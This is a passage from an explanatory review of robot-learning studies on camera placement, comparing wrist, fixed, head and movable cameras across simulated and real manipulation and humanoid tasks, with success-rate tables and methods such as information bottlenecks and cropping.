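Hsu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train policies on six simulated tasks adapted from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pressing a button or inserting a peg into a hole. They tested the policies with objects that started outside the range of positions used in training. This change is closer to an unseen level than a new tablecloth is.

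In two of the tasks, the wrist camera was not enough, and policies with only that camera did worse in both training and testing than policies with only a fixed camera. In one task, the gripper had to reach a goal to its left or right that the camera could not see at the start, and the gripper could not rise for a better view. In the other, a peg lay out of view on one side. The gripper could rise in that task, and the wrist-only policy eventually had some success in training by moving up to widen its view.

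These are the average success rates with new object positions across all six tasks:

| Cameras | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed | 55.6% |
| Wrist | 69.6% |
| Wrist and fixed | 67.4% |
| Wrist and fixed, with limited information from the fixed camera | 84.4% |
| Wrist and fixed, with limited information from both | 51.8% |
| Two fixed cameras, with limited information from one | 40.6% |

Adding the fixed camera seems to make little difference on average because it had opposite effects on different tasks. It greatly improved test performance on the two tasks where the wrist camera could not see enough, but clearly reduced it on button pressing and the ordinary peg task, where the wrist camera was sufficient and the fixed one gave the policy more details to overfit to.

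### Limiting what the fixed camera contributes

To limit the fixed camera's influence, Hsu and colleagues used a variational information bottleneck. The network converts the fixed camera's image o into a list of random numbers z, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depend on the image. Training adds the penalty

β KL[p(z | o), N(0, 1)],

which for each number equals

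β (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2.

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image incurs no penalty and carries no information. A number that encodes whether the goal is on the left (μ = −2) or the right (μ = 2), with σ = 0.1 in both cases, incurs a penalty of about 3.8β. Training therefore favors keeping the signal only if it improves the return estimates enough to outweigh the penalty. The wrist image is not penalized, so the policy can use it freely.

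This method improved on the ordinary two-camera policy in five tasks and matched it in the sixth. However, the researchers chose β using a separate sample of scenes from the test range, so the 84.4% probably overstates what the method would achieve without knowledge of the test conditions. The ordinary policies had no equivalent setting to tune.

The method also depends on a useful wrist view. *Merging and Disentangling Views in Visual Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Almuzairee, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 20 tasks with one arm-mounted camera and two fixed ones. The method learned quickly only when the arm camera was available, and it failed when the arm camera and one fixed camera were pointed away from the task. The paper's own method, which adds up the features from all the cameras and also trains the policy on each camera alone, succeeded 63% of the time,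 about the same as a policy trained on the one useful camera (62%). These tests did not include new layouts.

Cropping is a simpler way to limit a fixed camera. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, tested it on a real two-armed robot that learned three tabletop tasks from demonstrations. The robot had two wrist cameras, with a wide or a narrow view, and in some versions a fixed head camera. Each combination had ten trials per task. The score gives half its points for progress and half for finishing quickly and cleanly:

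| Head camera | Completed, wide wrist view | Score, wide | Completed, narrow wrist view | Score, narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | 70.4 | 27% | 39.2 |
| Full picture | 73% | 64.7 | 33% | 46.5 |
| Cropped to the work area | 87% | 79.5 | 57% | 57.9 |

With wide wrist cameras, adding the full head picture helped the robot complete more tasks, but its score fell because it finished less cleanly. The cropped picture did best on average, although it lowered the score in one of the three tasks. The cropped view is small and stays still, a combination that the window-size experiments in games did not test. Its advantage suggests that removing irrelevant surroundings can help even without centring the view. But the samples are small, and the researchers did not compare familiar scenes with shifted ones.

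### A humanoid that needed an outside view

*BeyondEgo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated humanoid on five tasks designed so that the decisive information is out of its head camera's view. The robot picks up a box, carries it to another table and puts it in a container. In one task, it backs down a corridor and has to turn into the correct branch. In another, furniture hides which of two passages leads to the right table.

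The policies learned from 500 demonstrations, not from reward, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The researchers tested them in 50 familiar scenes and 200 shifted ones with new layouts, objects, materials or lighting:

| Policy | Familiar scenes | Shifted scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head camera only | 48.0% | 23.5% |
| Head and outside cameras, both read by the vision-language model | 74.0% | 49.5% |
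| Head and outside cameras, outside view read by a separate image network | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| The same, trained with foresight | 92.0% | 65.0% |

Foresight here means an extra training task in which a second network predicted features of both cameras' images 0.6 seconds ahead. Its errors also trained a small part of the policy. The researchers removed this network before testing. Foresight added 8 points in familiar scenes and 10 in shifted ones, though the confidence intervals overlap. The outside camera had already added 36 and 31.5 points, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

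The outside camera did not close the generalisation gap. The head-only policy lost 24.5 points in shifted scenes, and the best policy lost 27. The best policy still succeeded nearly three times as often as the head-only policy in shifted scenes because it was much better at the tasks overall.

The outside camera mainly reduced turning errors. The average error in predicted turning speed fell from 0.0215 to 0.0078, while errors in the arm movements rose slightly. Foresight barely changed the turning error (0.0077). These figures come from the policies' training demonstrations, so they measure how well the policies fitted that data rather than how well they generalised.

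The corridor task gives better evidence about foresight. Without foresight, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 shifted scenes. When it predicted only the head camera's future view, it succeeded 24 times and took the wrong branch five times. Predicting only the outside view gave 27 successes and four wrong turns, and predicting both views gave 31 successes and one wrong turn. Yang and colleagues don't report wrong turns for the policy without foresight, so it is unclear how many foresight prevented.

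The outside camera's position also affected the success rate. In the same corridor scenes, the robot succeeded 77.5% of the time with a central camera, 72.5% with one on the right and 60.0% with one on the left, where objects blocked more of the view. A fixed camera also becomes less useful if the robot walks out of its range.

### First-person video as training data

Robotics researchers also use first-person video of people to pretrain robot policies. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining on 5,000 hours of such video with pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. After further training on the same robot data, the model pretrained on human video had a success rate 52.5% higher on familiar real-robot tasks and 90% higher on unfamiliar ones. They attribute this to the greater variety of scenes and activities in the human video. The comparison tests the source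 of the training data, not where to put the robot's camera, so it is not evidence for agent-centric observations over static ones.

### Looking around, and looking past obstacles

Many games show the same kind of view wherever the player goes. A robot's movements, however, can bring the goal into view or hide it, and a robot with a movable camera can look around without moving its body.

Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, tested this with an arm that had to pick up an eraser and put it on a shelf. They trained policies for each camera on the same demonstrations. Reinforcement learning controlled only the swivelling camera, with a reward for looking where the arm's policy could best predict the demonstrated movements:

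| Camera | Pick up and place | Place after the shelf moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrist | 100% | 10% |
| Fixed | 0% | – |
| Wrist and fixed | 60% | 40% |
| Swivelling | 60% | 100% |

The robot did best with the wrist camera when the objects were in view, but with that camera it could not search for the shelf after the shelf moved. Memory would not have solved this problem, since the robot had never seen the shelf's new position. The fixed camera failed because its image was too coarse for a precise grasp, so its score of 0% is weak evidence about frames of reference.

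A movable camera can help even when a fixed one covers the whole workspace. *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) compared a movable head camera with such a fixed camera on a simulated humanoid. Both sets of policies learned from the same demonstrations and also had wrist cameras. The head camera raised average success by 8 to 26 points, depending on the set-up, perhaps because it could give a closer view of the target. However, the comparison may have favoured the head camera, because the human operators used its picture when they recorded the demonstrations. Policies trained on several tasks at once still did much worse when objects or the robot started in new positions.

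Objects can also block the view of a camera mounted on a robot, which rarely happens in games seen from above. A box in the robot's arms, for example, can hide obstacles at its feet. In *Vision in Action* (2025), policies with a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras often failed because something blocked the view. A movable head camera could look inside a shelf to find a cup. But adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered success by 18.33% on average, so extra views can reduce performance even when they contain useful information.

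A wrist camera also makes the policy less dependent on a fixed camera's exact position. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), moving the fixed camera lowered success by 19.0 points for a policy with both cameras and by 67.2 points for a policy with only the fixed one. But the two-camera policy relied heavily on its wrist view. In the tests with a moved fixed camera, blacking out the fixed camera lowered the policy's success from 80.5% to 66.6%, while blacking out the wrist camera lowered it to 0.2%.

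*WARP-VLA* (2026) reports large drops in success when the wrist camera's viewpoint differs from the one used in training. A game that centres the picture on the player in software avoids this problem because the player's offset from the centre is always zero.
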